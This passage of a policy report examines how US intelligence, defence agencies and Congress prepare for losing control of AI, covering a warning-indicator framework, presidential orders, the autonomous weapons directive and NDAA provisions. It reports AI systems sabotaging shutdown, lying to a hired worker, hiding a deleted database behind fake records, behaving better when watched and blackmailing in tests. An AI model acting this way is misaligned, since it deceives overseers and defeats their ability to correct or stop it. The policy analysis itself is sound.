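The next public evidence should come from the 2027 edition, due on 1 February. The mandate will be a weaker excuse by then because President Trump put the director in charge of an AI task force in October 2026.

### A Cold War method for spotting loss of control

Intelligence agencies already have a method for anticipating threats, called *indications and warning*. American analysts used it during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments in time to respond. They listed what an enemy would probably do first, such as building up military equipment, and watched for it. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology proposed using the method to watch for loss of control over AI. Steven Kelly, who wrote the proposal with two others, had worked for the FBI and on the staff of the National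 Security Council.

With one of the Institute's seven indicators as an example, the method works like this:

1. Analysts define the event they want warning of, which here is loss of control.
2. They list *indicators*, which are kinds of behaviour that would suggest the event is approaching. One is unauthorised resource acquisition, in which a system obtains access, data or human help beyond its authorised limits.
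3. They work out what traces each indicator would leave. A system that was acquiring resources might send unusual requests to other software, open unexpected network connections, ask for odd permissions or try to copy data out.
4. They watch for those traces. A documented case is an *indication*, meaning evidence that the behaviour they predicted has occurred.
5. They combine the indications into a warning level and carry out whatever response they have planned for that level.

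The Institute's levels run from 0 to 5. If AI agents sought extra permissions only in laboratory tests, the level would be 1. An isolated case in a company's live systems would raise it to 2, and a consistent pattern across several companies to 3. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, several indicators in one case, concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, controls have failed, corrective measures do not work and the harm is large. The Institute left detailed countermeasures to later publications, so the fifth step is incomplete.

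The other six indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, pursuing a goal that only looked right in training, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. The Institute reported that all seven had already appeared in tests or in real use. Its evidence includes initial trials by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100.

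The evidence for resource acquisition is weaker, and the Institute did not attach that label to any of its eleven groups of examples. The closest example is a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, in which testers asked the model to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The model hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely wrote that it had a vision impairment. It is debatable whether the model exceeded its authority, because it was carrying out a task its testers had set.

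The levels also need clearer definitions. The Institute counted three indicators in the case of the coding system that wiped a production database, because the system had also created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion. As an isolated event, this case belongs at Level 2. But the conditions for Level 4 include concealment, measurable harm and three indicators in a single case, and the Institute did not make clear whether a case must meet all the conditions or only some. It took no position on the current level.

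Access to the evidence is a bigger difficulty. Cold War analysts could watch foreign armies from outside, but usually only a company or its customer can see that an AI agent has opened an unapproved connection. Systems may also behave better when watched. OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test. A low warning level could therefore mean either that systems are safe or that they behaved better because they detected the monitoring.

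The Institute also acknowledged that systems might fail in ways nobody has listed, that companies might already have deployed them widely by Level 4, and that events might move too fast for people to respond. It intended the framework for policymakers, companies and researchers, and did not ask the intelligence agencies to run it. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 lists loss of control among the incidents that the Energy Department might evaluate.

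### Los Alamos and an attacker that nobody can deter

The Energy Department also owns the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, including Los Alamos in New Mexico. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), three researchers affiliated with Los Alamos, argued that an AI outside human control would be a new class of attacker, but they were mostly concerned with rivals. Weapons programmes take decades, and the Navy expects its new Columbia-class submarines to serve until late in the century. If AI speeds up science, an adversary could find a way to defeat such a weapon long before the United States can replace it.

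They gave less space to rogue AI but treated it as a possible threat on the scale of a hostile state. They cited research in which models deceived their overseers, were more persuasive than people and showed some potential to copy themselves. They saw a "blind spot" in security doctrine because defence planners prepare for states and human groups, not for a machine acting on its own.

Generous and colleagues mainly argued that deterrence might fail against an AI. A threat of punishment works only if an adversary notices it, weighs the consequences and changes course. An AI that could copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy might have little to fear from sanctions, courts or even bombs. Danzig had discounted deterrence because accidents have no attacker. Generous and colleagues thought there could be an attacker that does not respond to threats, though they considered this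 unlikely in the near term.

They proposed three preparations and thought all of them would need legislation. The first was disciplined monitoring, including a computer with no outside connections where researchers could study rogue AI in realistic conditions. They also wanted dedicated teams and resources in place in case a malicious AI escaped.

Their remaining proposal was greater secrecy. Developers train AI on published accounts of how people detect and counter malicious behaviour, which the researchers compared to giving an enemy the war plans. The same concern applies to the Institute for Security and Technology's list of indicators, which is public and therefore available to the developers of future models.

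Describing rogue AI as a "threat actor" is useful because security agencies know how to monitor an adversary, protect their own plans and prepare response teams. But the term is a poor fit for malfunctions like the Patriot battery's, and it draws attention away from whoever built and released the system.

The researchers' near-term plan for the laboratories contains no measure specific to rogue AI. It centres on an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a supercomputing facility where AI agents would look for military breakthroughs and threats that rivals might develop. The researchers wrote that no theory predicts what 100,000 agents on a supercomputer could discover, and that the only way to find out is to try. They did not discuss how a laboratory would keep so many agents within their limits.

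## Orders to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies

Unlike the annual assessment, orders from the President or a department head are binding on officials. Between October 2024 and June 2026, American defence and intelligence agencies received three such orders about AI. President Biden signed the first, NSM-25. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued the strategy that ranked moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, and in June President Trump replaced Biden's order with his own, NSPM-11. All three treat AI as a competition with other countries, though none names China in its public text.

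### Biden's 2024 memorandum

Biden wrote in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) that the government would risk "losing ground to strategic competitors" unless it acted with "responsible speed". He wanted to attract more skilled immigrants and to keep the most advanced computing facilities in the United States. He also gave intelligence officials 90 days to recommend better ways of spotting foreign threats to American AI companies.

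Biden also prepared for failures in American systems, which the USCC did not do when it called for a race to AGI a month later. He wrote that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" and listed nine risks that agencies had to watch for in their own use of AI. Only one was mainly about adversaries. The others included malfunctions and human mistakes, such as operators misunderstanding a system's limits, models revealing secret training data, and systems performing badly on tasks outside their training. Misalignment was not on the list, although Biden's definition of AI safety covered "unintended behavior".

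Biden divided the testing of new models among several agencies. The AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, had 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the time, before their public release, though companies could refuse. The institute would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether it could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior". The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, would run secret tests of models' hacking abilities, and the Energy Department would test their nuclear knowledge. Most of this work was about what a malicious person could do with a model, and only the tests of autonomous behaviour came close to addressing loss of control.

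Agencies had to judge whether a model was suitable for their own use, and Biden ordered a separate framework to guide these decisions. It would set out which uses of AI were too risky to allow and which were "high-impact", meaning that an AI's output would be a main basis for a decision that could seriously endanger national security or people's rights. Agencies had to test high-impact systems, keep monitoring them afterwards, and train and supervise the people who used them. Each agency would have a Chief AI Officer with primary responsibility for managing the risks.

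Biden was less exact about human control. He required military use of AI to stay "within a responsible human chain of command and control", so some officer would always answer for what a system did. This is weaker than requiring a person to approve each action.

Biden expected safety and speed to support each other, and wrote that building the means to test AI was essential to preserving American leadership. The NSCAI had made much the same argument in 2021, but neither version helped an official whose tests were running late. Biden addressed that problem by letting agencies waive the high-impact rules for a critical mission, but only through a formal process.

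### "Speed wins"

Hegseth had much less patience with formal processes. In the Department of War memorandum of 9 January 2026, under the heading "Speed Wins", he wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future". He ranked the two risks a few lines later, and the Navy has repeated his ranking in its own strategy.

The rest of the memorandum sets out procedures based on that ranking. Hegseth wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a "primary procurement criterion". Under NSM-25, the Energy Department could spend 30 days on its initial nuclear evaluation alone. Testers can start earlier if a company shares its model before release, but a tester who finds a serious problem in the fourth week has little time to investigate it.

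The board that can waive "non-statutory requirements" meets every month, and its power appears to cover testing rules that exist only as department policy, such as the directive on autonomous weapons. Hegseth wrote that the department must eliminate "blockers to" a list that includes "test and evaluation and certification". This could mean either that red tape is slowing the tests or that the tests are themselves red tape. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the second reading.

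Hegseth also ordered officials to track how fast the leading projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Future funding depends mainly on the last two measures. He did not ask for a count of errors, near misses or occasions when a system exceeded its limits. A bad enough failure would show up in the mission figures, but a manager whose budget depends on usage has little reason to look for smaller ones.

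One of the seven leading projects, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another project, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million staff access to commercial models.

In the strategy, Hegseth called for models free from company policies that might limit lawful military uses, and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. A company that signs such a contract can't use its own terms of service to forbid a use the law allows.

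Delays in updating military software can kill. *Off Target* (CNAS, 2026) recounts how a timing error in a Patriot battery's software let an Iraqi Scud missile through at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991, killing 28 American soldiers. The Army had already written a fix, but it didn't reach Dhahran until the next day. That update repaired one known fault in a familiar system, whereas a new AI model replaces the old one entirely and may have faults that nobody has found yet.

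### What "imperfect alignment" could mean

Hegseth did not define alignment. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office defines it more broadly than AI researchers do. According to CNAS, the office uses the word to mean how well a model's behavior and answers reflect people's preferences or values. That definition could cover a chatbot's politics, and Hegseth complained later in the memorandum about models with "ideological 'tuning'".

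Hegseth might also have meant "alignment" only in a bureaucratic sense, that offices need not agree on everything before they start. He elsewhere used "aligned" for policies that agree with one another, and the paragraph that contains the ranking is about adoption rates and cycle times. CNAS read the sentence in its technical sense, which seems the most likely, but a commander could reasonably ask which sense Hegseth meant.

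The answer matters because the sentence applies to every kind of system. An officer could reasonably accept imperfect alignment in a tool that drafts travel orders, since somebody will notice the mistakes and they do little harm. That reasoning does not apply to an agent that helps run a battle, but Hegseth made no exception for one.

### The objection from CNAS

The paper *Off Target* agreed with Hegseth that the matter was urgent, but argued that misalignment is a separate problem from ordinary unreliability. The reasons it gave make misalignment hard to trade off against speed.

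A neural network learns from data and rewards instead of following rules that engineers write line by line, and it can learn the wrong thing. In one experiment, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. In another, researchers trained a program to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a course. When they moved the coin, the program still went to the right-hand end. No adversary had interfered with either system, and both had performed well in training.

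More capability helps a system that is merely unreliable, but it may make a misaligned one more dangerous. CNAS gives the example of a targeting system that has learned to aim at the wrong things and gets better at finding them as it improves. If this is right, replacing each model with a more powerful one every few months will not fix the problem and could make it worse.

A commander who trades alignment for speed also needs to know roughly how misaligned the system is, and tests may not reveal that. In some tests, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs more than 80 percent of the time that it suspected it was being tested, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When the company suppressed the parts of the model associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often.

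The researchers acknowledged that their evidence has limits. Some of the worst behaviour came from contrived scenarios, such as one in which models could blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. As of March 2026, misalignment had been more severe in experiments than in real use. Some newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic had also become more capable while misbehaving less, so greater capability may worsen misalignment but does not always do so.

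War may make AI systems harder to control because it constantly produces situations they were not trained for. Developers also try to make their models honest and harmless, while soldiers and spies need systems that will keep secrets, deceive an enemy and help to use force, but only with authorisation.

The researchers wanted agencies to run exercises in which a red team plays a misaligned model and tries to get past the agency's safeguards. They advised buying from at least two independent developers, so that one company's model could check another's. They also warned agencies not to punish companies whose models reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning, because the companies might respond by training the models to hide such intentions. They hoped officials would take up such ideas under the defence law for 2026, including through a senior committee on advanced AI that the law requires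 the Pentagon to set up.

Only some of this conflicts with Hegseth's strategy, since he also wanted several competing suppliers. But the exercises would take time, and a waiver board could decide there was no time for them.

### A supplier's limits as a supply-chain risk

The Pentagon was soon in a public dispute over whether its suppliers could restrict how it used their AI. In contract talks in February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the department not use its Claude models to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI. According to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts. In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its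 classified networks. Many federal agencies kept using Claude in some form, and by September the dispute was in federal court.

American procurement law uses the term "supply chain risk" for the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. Hegseth applied it to an American company that had openly told him what it would not allow. His worry was practical, since a commander can't rely on a tool whose supplier may object to how it is used. But the company's limit on weapons was also relevant to self-inflicted risk. CNAS traces the dispute partly to different views on how to deal with unreliable or misaligned models in military settings. Excluding the company settled who made the rules but didn't resolve whether any current model was reliable enough to control a weapon.

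Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks it is also unsettled whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress has the authority to draw such lines. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he says Congress should draw them.

### Trump's replacement for NSM-25

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* says Biden's order had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and fostered dependence on single vendors. The second complaint is hard to reconcile with Biden's text, which called for purchasing rules that would give the government "a wide range of AI systems", though agencies may still have come to depend on single vendors.

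The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four "pillars":

- **Adoption:** agencies should remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** they should mostly buy and modify commercial or open-source technology, from many suppliers.
- **Assurance:** they must make sure that the AI they adopt is dependable and stays under control.
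- **Accountability:** they may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for this.

Under the assurance pillar, agencies must ensure that AI systems are "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Trump defined steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", and an operator who lacks it has largely lost control. Five months after Hegseth told commanders to accept imperfect alignment, Trump told them to buy systems designed to be aligned. This is still a modest standard, since a system can escape control whatever its designers intended.

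Trump also required "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" and gave the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of War, acting through the head of the NSA, 120 days to submit standard methods for it. Other officials were to plan a test range for national security AI, if Congress provided the money. Trump did not say what an agency should do when the newest model is available but has not yet passed its tests. He defined "AI incident response" to include recovery from "technical malfunctions" as well as attacks, but no instruction in the public text uses the term.

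The assurance pillar also contains Trump's response to the Anthropic dispute. Agencies must ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable or degrade an AI system that the forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the order's policies, but agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

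This protects troops from a supplier switching off a system during an operation, but it also removes a possible safeguard. If a company discovered that one of its models had begun to deceive users, it could withdraw the model from its other customers at once, but it would need the government's approval to disable the military's copies. Until the government approved, the armed forces would depend on their own ability to notice the problem and act on it.

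### The directive on autonomous weapons

Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and told him to review the policy every year. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the original in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Officials sometimes describe this policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The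 directive doesn't require this, and it covers the approval of weapons that choose their own targets.

Three senior officials must approve a weapon of this kind twice. Before development begins, they check that the design will keep an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that the weapon will stop or ask an operator for instructions if it can't. They also require a preliminary legal review and plans for testing. Before forces field the weapon, the officials check the results of realistic tests, which must include checks for "unanticipated emergent behavior". Operators need a clear way to switch functions off, and engineers must be able to reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended. If its algorithms later change enough to fall outside the original approval, both reviews start again.

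These are the most detailed precautions against self-inflicted harm that the Pentagon has published for its own weapons, but they have wide exceptions. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base against sudden missile attacks don't need the reviews, probably including a Patriot battery in automatic mode. The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, or to AI systems that aren't weapons.

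The last exclusion may matter most for new AI. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If Hegseth adopted that definition, parts of Agent Network could need senior approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours smaller changes.

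Reviewers also have trouble keeping up. Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that testing a model can take longer than building its successor, and that even a small change in training can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. They suggest placing legal and military advisers inside defence companies so that review runs alongside development instead of starting when the weapon is finished. This might save time without dropping any checks, but it would be harder to arrange for a commercial model that the Pentagon first receives around the time of its public release.

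Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days was long enough to work out how changes to the directive might endanger American troops. He asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on those troops. He also warned that a host country might restrict American access to its bases after an accident, which could give an adversary a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded system.

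The update was due by 3 September 2026, but there is no sign that the Pentagon has published it. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton still described the two-stage review as current policy. Outsiders would struggle to tell how the Pentagon applied any new version. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process.

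### The NSA and unreleased models

On 2 June, three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed an executive order that gave the NSA a role in evaluating commercial models. According to Klare, the agency decides when a system is advanced enough to be a "covered frontier model" and sets up a way for developers to submit such systems for independent review before release. Submission is voluntary, as it was under Biden, but Biden had given the leading role to a civilian institute.

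The order was mainly a response to concern about hacking. Anthropic had revealed that its Claude Mythos model was extremely good at finding flaws in computer code, and experts expected other companies, including Chinese ones, to catch up soon. Trump therefore ordered a clearinghouse through which the government and industry could find and repair weaknesses. Klare says evidence of models evading their developers' restrictions also influenced the administration. A review for dangerous hacking skills would not necessarily detect that behaviour, because a model can be very good at hacking and still do only what its users ask.

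The arrangement gives an intelligence agency a regular way to examine an American company's unreleased model, but only if the company agrees. The analysts behind the annual threat assessment have no regular way to do this.

### Did the June orders favour caution?

Klare reads the two June orders as a turn towards caution after Trump spent a year and a half mostly removing restrictions. Nguyen sees NSPM-11 as an attempt to make speed and safeguards "joint requirements rather than a trade-off". Michael Horowitz, who once ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for autonomous weapons reviews, finds more continuity with Biden's order than change. But he doubts that people will trust this administration to carry it out.

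Others saw the opposite. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first, and the privacy group EPIC titled its piece *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

Much of this disagreement comes from comparing NSPM-11 with different documents. NSPM-11 is more cautious than Hegseth's strategy, which has no equivalent of the assurance pillar. It is less demanding than Biden's NSM-25, because Trump cancelled that order and its "associated guidance", including the special rules for high-impact uses and the requirement for a Chief AI Officer in every agency. Trump gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy, which could restore some of these protections.

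He did not withdraw the January strategy either, but he told Hegseth to bring the department's policies into line with NSPM-11, so the sentence about imperfect alignment may eventually disappear. Until then, commanders have one order to accept imperfect alignment and another to ensure that systems are steerable, and they can cite one or the other to justify almost any decision about a doubtful model.

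### The four questions put to the three orders

| Question | NSM-25, October 2024 | Hegseth's strategy, January 2026 | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | Foreign competitors and spies, but also accidents, misuse and poor performance at home | Adversaries who move faster, and the Pentagon's own bureaucracy | Adversaries, suppliers who could disable a system, and unreliable AI |
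| Remedy | Faster adoption, with testing, banned uses and extra rules for high-impact systems | New models within 30 days, waivers and "any lawful use" contracts | Faster adoption from many suppliers, with standard tests and no outside off switch |
| Who is responsible for loss of control | A Chief AI Officer in each agency, for AI risks in general | Nobody, though each leading project has one person responsible for delivery | Commanders and agency heads, but mainly for lawful use |
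| What gives way when speed and control conflict | Control, if an agency obtains a formal waiver | Control | Unstated |

The accountability pillar of NSPM-11 is less reassuring than its name suggests. Trump made commanders answerable under it for censorship, bias, surveillance and civil liberties, but he put controllability under the assurance pillar, which is a duty of the "national security enterprise" as a whole. A commander whose AI system spied on Americans would clearly have broken the order, but it would be much harder to say who had broken it if the system stopped responding to its operators.

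## A law that tells the Pentagon to plan for AGI

Congress had already used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026 to make a group of senior officials think about that kind of failure. The act became law on 18 December 2025, three weeks before Hegseth issued his strategy. Congress passes an NDAA every year to set defence policy and authorise military spending, and members attach other proposals to it because it nearly always passes. Section 1535 requires the Secretary of Defense to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to plan for AI up to and including AGI. Only Congress can repeal this requirement, whereas Trump could cancel Biden's memorandum himself.

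### The committee's members and duties

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text, which gives seats on the committee to the holders of thirteen posts. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The other members are the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget, and the Chief Digital and AI Officer. The secretary of defence can add others. Congress did not name the under secretary for policy, who helps review autonomous weapons, or the director of operational testing, whose office checks how weapons perform in realistic conditions.

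The committee has six duties:

| Subject | What the committee must do |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon's own systems | Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, and for reducing its risks |
| | Analyse how advanced AI in the Pentagon's networks would affect operations and commanders |
| | Develop a strategy for adoption and oversight, covering guardrails, human override, resources and measurable goals |
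| Adversaries | Assess how they may use AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
| | Analyse the threat from their advanced AI and develop defences against it |
| The technology in general | Forecast which models, chips and other technologies could lead to AGI |

Half of the committee's duties concern American systems, a much larger share than in the intelligence agencies' threat assessment. Most of those duties are about how to adopt AI well. Only one mentions human override. It requires the committee to assess how advanced AI would affect commanders, including "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence". Congress required a study of that capability but did not require that systems have it.

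The guardrails are also limited. They must preserve human decision-making only "to the extent practical", and they must prevent "misuse", which normally means a person using a system badly. The section does not mention loss of control or misalignment. An override would do little against a system that hides what it is doing, because nobody would know to use it. The duty to reduce risks could cover such a system, but only if the members read it that way.

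### How the text changed on its way through Congress

The section grew from a bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with the same co-chairs, the same deadlines and nearly the same members, but it focused more on getting AGI than on governing it. The bill required the adoption strategy to include "ethical and policy guardrails" without stating their purpose, and it did not mention human override. Rounds also wanted the committee to consider how to pay for AGI through purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees, which resemble the long contracts the USCC had requested.

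By December, lawmakers had removed the financing ideas and added the policy on reducing risks, technical guardrails, the assessment of human override and a requirement to meet at least every three months. Rounds's bill had referred to adversaries' progress "towards the goal of achieving" AGI, which assumes that they have that goal. The law instead refers to "any pursuit" of AGI, which better fits the thin public evidence about China.

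Rounds's bill defined AGI, but Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that the enacted text does not. This may weaken the law, because officials can decide for themselves whether AGI is close. But most of the duties cover "advanced" AI and do not depend on anyone agreeing that AGI has arrived, so the omission matters less than it might.

### A committee out of public view

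Secretary Hegseth had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, found no public evidence as of 30 June that the committee existed or had met. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced it since. Hegseth may still have met the deadline, because Congress did not require the Pentagon to tell anyone that it had set up the committee.

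Basumallik and colleagues think such a committee could push a large bureaucracy to prepare for something it would otherwise neglect, but they also see how it could fail. Congress gave it no staff or budget, and it may meet only three or four times before its report is due, whereas Hegseth's waiver board meets every month. Its members already have demanding jobs and may hand the work to subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress but postpones resolving the difficult disagreements.

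The clearest sign of interest from Congress is a letter about the committee that Senator Jim Banks sent to Hegseth in March 2026, asking for a staff briefing within 60 days. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Banks, 2026) reproduces the letter, in which he suggests six areas of focus. All of them concern China or the competition with it, including how far behind Chinese models are, how China might sabotage American AI development and how to find secret Chinese data centres. Banks also asked whether AI could become good enough at AI research to improve itself rapidly, and whether that would give one country a lasting lead. He did not ask whether an American system that improved itself might escape its operators, so a committee that took its agenda from his letter could neglect half of its duties.

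### Testing the models already in use

Section 1533 of the same law deals with current AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) sets out the timetable. A team led by the Chief Digital and AI Officer must be set up by June 2026 and write a standard framework for assessing models by June 2027. The framework must cover performance, documentation, testing, security and ethical principles, but Congress set no minimum score. The Pentagon then has until January 2028 to assess every "major" AI system, and must brief Congress within 30 days of each milestone. Companies release new frontier models several times a year, so some systems could be obsolete before the Pentagon assesses them. To count as major, a system must also have at least 500 users a year, which would exclude a battle-management agent used by a few dozen staff officers.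 Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

Section 1061 also requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days if it waives its own directive on autonomous weapons, and to explain why, for which weapon and for how long. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. The section doesn't restrict waivers, but an official who expects to justify one in writing may be slower to grant it. Kraus thinks the law's more cautious sections arguably conflict with Hegseth's tolerance for risk, and that the Pentagon may carry out the assessment framework with less attention to safety than the text suggests.

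### Two amendments about AGI

In June 2026, two House members from North Carolina proposed amendments to the next year's NDAA that would have changed the Pentagon's planning in different ways.

Pat Harrigan, a Republican, proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026). It would have created a permanent team of analysts to follow China's progress, a research programme on countermeasures and a study of whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself in a secure project. The study would have covered the chain of command, espionage and emergency plans, which is more than the USCC attached to its own proposal. The initiative also addressed failure at home by planning exercises on AGI crises and teaching generals about "safety, alignment, and control challenges", but these were small parts of a long text that was mostly about adversaries.

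*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Foushee, 2026), by the Democrat Valerie Foushee, called for a review of catastrophic risks from the Pentagon's own use of advanced AI. The review would cover loss of control, "including artificial intelligence systems that resist shutdown or evade oversight" and that nobody can reliably contain or terminate. This description is close to the Institute for Security and Technology's definition and much more specific than anything in Section 1535. The review would also cover gaps in the controls that let people override or stop an AI agent.

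Foushee's proposal would have given the Secretary 180 days to report to Congress and a year to set criteria for deciding that a system posed "an unacceptable risk to human control". It would have barred the Pentagon from spending money on a system that failed the review.

A separate clause went further and would probably have been unworkable. It banned spending on any advanced system that showed it could resist shutdown, evade oversight or materially deceive its operators without human authorisation, whether or not it succeeded. "Advanced" included any system trained with more than 10²³ computing operations, a level that OpenAI's GPT-3 passed in 2020. Read strictly, the clause would have barred spending on OpenAI's o3 because of its behaviour in Palisade Research's shutdown tests. It also covered systems that could behave this way after foreseeable modification, which might describe nearly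 every frontier model. The clause had no waiver and did not depend on the Secretary's criteria, so it would have left little to decide through the careful process elsewhere in the amendment.

Foushee and Harrigan submitted their texts to the House Rules Committee, which chooses the amendments the House will debate. It is not clear that either text got any further.

### Keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons

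The Senate Armed Services Committee did not go as far as Foushee, but its language has a better chance of becoming law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the committee's draft NDAA, finished on 10 June, prohibits using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Most of the AI language came from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

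A law would bind later presidents, unlike the declaration the NSCAI wanted or the agreement between Biden and Xi. But the ban covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the Pentagon could still use AI in early warning. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee left it out.

The rest of the Senate language may matter more for everyday AI systems, which the directive on autonomous weapons does not cover. Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), which summarises the original bill, says operators must be able to detect unintended behaviour and manually deactivate "any deployed AI-enabled system". The committee's version, according to Liang, requires ways to stop a system and fail-safes that return it to manual control. It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, none of which Hegseth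 asked his project leaders to count.

The Senate Armed Services Committee also wants the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly. Its summary of the bill lists these rules next to a plan to deploy AI agents across the department "at scale and speed". The office that would test the covered systems may have too little money to do it well, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate text leaves unclear whether officials could still waive reviews.

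The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The new policy would have to include a way to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force.

Neither version appears to have become law. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The next day, senators withdrew a motion to begin considering theirs, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Lawmakers were still arguing over the bill on 12 November, though the dispute Ioanes (2026) describes in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* is about cooperation with Israel rather than AI. The delay is not unusual. Negotiators published the previous year's compromise only in December (DefenseScoop, *NDAA would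 mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*), and it became law that month.

### An owner and a date, but no required finding

Until Congress passes the new act, Section 1535 is its main instruction to the Pentagon about AGI. Under it, the deputy secretary or the vice chairman could take responsibility for addressing the risk of loss of control. The deputy secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027, a day before the intelligence agencies' next threat assessment is due, and must publish the unclassified part. Trump's June order set no deadline for public reporting on loss of control.

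These are only possible owners because Congress did not specify what they must establish. They could comply with the law by describing the Pentagon's override controls in general terms, without estimating how often an override would fail or naming an official who can order a system off. The deputy secretary is also an awkward choice to report on human control, since that official can waive the reviews of autonomous weapons.

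Congress was also unclear about whether speed or control should take priority when they conflict. Section 1535 calls for "risk-informed" adoption, which could justify favoring either. In Section 1513, which covers protecting AI systems from tampering and other security threats, Congress told officials to weigh the benefits of greater security against the drawbacks of slowing development, but let them decide how to balance the two.

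The committee will continue until the end of 2027, eleven months after the report, with nothing more to deliver. Members of Congress could use that time to ask which AI systems in service have a tested override, and whether it worked.

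## A crisis exercise in which the attacker is nobody's weapon

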